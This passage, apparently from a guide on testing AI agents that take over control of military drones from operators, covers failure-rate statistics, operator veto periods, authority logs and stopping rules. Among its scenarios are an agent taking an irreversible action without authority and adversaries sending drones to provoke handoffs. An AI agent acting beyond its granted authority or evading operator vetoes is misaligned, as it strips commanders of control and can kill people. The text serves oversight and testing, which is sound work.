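After 100 trials without a failure, *p* is about 3%, so the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 33. For larger tests, the bound is roughly 3 / *n*, so it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a rate below one in 1,000. If one trial fails, the unit needs about 4,700 trials in total to support the same rate. If engineers change the software to fix that failure, the count should normally start again, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

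In 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties. At that rate, a trial with 100 sorties would have had a 99.5% chance of ending without such a loss.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten operators could complete 3,000 handoffs by doing 300 each, but some failures depend on the person. For example, some people might be unable to hear the takeover tone over the radio. If none of the ten has this problem, up to 26% of all operators could still have it, by the same calculation with *n* = 10. Repeating the test with the same ten people would hardly reduce that figure.

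Engineers can run the software through thousands of simulated flights overnight, but they can't test operators at that rate. A unit may therefore have strong evidence that the drone turns back at the edge of the corridor and much weaker evidence that an operator will veto a bad takeover. The unit should rely on the operator's veto only as far as that weaker evidence supports.

### Experienced operators and combat stress

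After early tests with whoever is available, the unit should repeat the main comparisons with the people who will use the system. O'Hara and Higgins recommend confirming laboratory findings with professional operators in real settings. The unit should check what "experienced" means, because in Rowan's studies it meant a one-hour training session before the day of the experiment. To be realistic, a test mission should last long enough for people to get bored and tired, and include the paperwork, radio traffic and equipment faults of an ordinary day.

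Yoked controls become impractical at this stage, since no commander would let an agent take over at irrelevant moments during a real operation. *Using Pair-Wise Rankings in the Assessment of Adaptive Aiding* (Gruenwald, Middendorf and colleagues, 2017) proposes a substitute. Eighteen people who had done simulated drone surveillance compared 16 situations, two at a time, and chose the harder of each pair. They ranked searching a crowd through a blurred camera while answering an arithmetic question as the hardest, choosing it in 14.9 of its 15 comparisons on average. They almost never chose following a target the operator had already found, with a clear picture and nothing else to do.

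Analysts can then check whether help came on in the situations people ranked as hard. The participants were 21 years old on average, so a military unit would need rankings from its own operators. The method also can't detect when an operator is exhausted in an easy situation, and it doesn't measure whether the help did any good.

Simulation can reproduce noise, heat, lost sleep and a failing radio, but not the belief that one is about to die, the death of a friend an hour earlier, or the knowledge that a wrong approval will kill real people. STAR-SKY measures stress with questionnaires and body sensors, but a participant who flies into missile range risks only a bad score. Fear may slow operators' vetoes or make operators more likely to stay silent.

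A unit can partly allow for this by giving the agent less authority at first than the tests would support. It should also have some of its own people play an enemy who knows the triggers. An opponent who learns that two drones make the agent take over routing may send two cheap ones just to cause a handoff.

### Records of who held authority

After an accident, a reviewer has to establish who had the right to decide, who was actually in control, and what each of them knew. A recording of the vehicle's movements isn't enough. For drone A, the record of one takeover might look like this, with invented times:

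| Time | Event | Who has authority over A | Who is flying A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:41:00.0 | Operator sends a command | Operator | Operator |
| 05:41:20.0 | Agent announces takeover after 20 seconds of silence | Operator | Nobody; A holds its course |
| 05:41:30.0 | Veto period ends with no response | Agent | Nobody; A holds its course |
| 05:41:30.4 | A accepts the agent's first command | Agent | Agent |
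| 05:42:10.0 | Operator says "my aircraft" | Operator | Agent |
| 05:42:10.6 | A accepts the operator's first command | Operator | Operator |

At 05:42:10.3, the operator has authority but the agent is still flying A. If A hits a power line at that moment, anyone relying on a log that recorded only "operator took control at 05:42:10" would wrongly blame the operator.

Each entry should also include the trigger's reading and threshold, the versions of the software and the agreement, and the state of the radio link. It must distinguish the operator's approval from a lack of response. The US nuclear regulator's guidance, which O'Hara and Higgins helped to write, calls for a system to identify what triggered a coming change, warn the operator in time to override it, and confirm that it has happened. The log should record when each message appeared on the operator's screen and the evidence displayed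 beside it, although this can't prove that the operator read them.

The drone and the control station should each keep a copy, because either may be lost or out of contact. Their clocks must agree closely, because a one-second error could make a veto that arrived just in time appear late.

### When to stop deployment

The unit should set its stopping rules before testing and give someone outside the programme the power to apply them. Any of the following should stop deployment until engineers have fixed the problem and the unit has repeated the relevant tests:

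- The agent takes an irreversible action without authority, even once.
- A command to stop or take back control fails, and the cause is unknown.
- Operators often give the wrong answer when testers ask who is controlling a vehicle or weapon. Fifteen people in 40 missing a switch would be far too many for anything armed.
- Operators can't stop planted attacks on friendly aircraft at the rate the unit set beforehand.
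- Reviewers can't reconstruct from the records who held authority at some point in a test mission.
- Operators routinely switch the system off, or approve everything it proposes.
- Someone has changed the software, the thresholds or the type of mission since the tests.

If adaptive help does no better than yoked help, the unit may still be able to keep the agent. It can drop the trigger and let operators switch the help on themselves, if this simpler arrangement passes the same tests.
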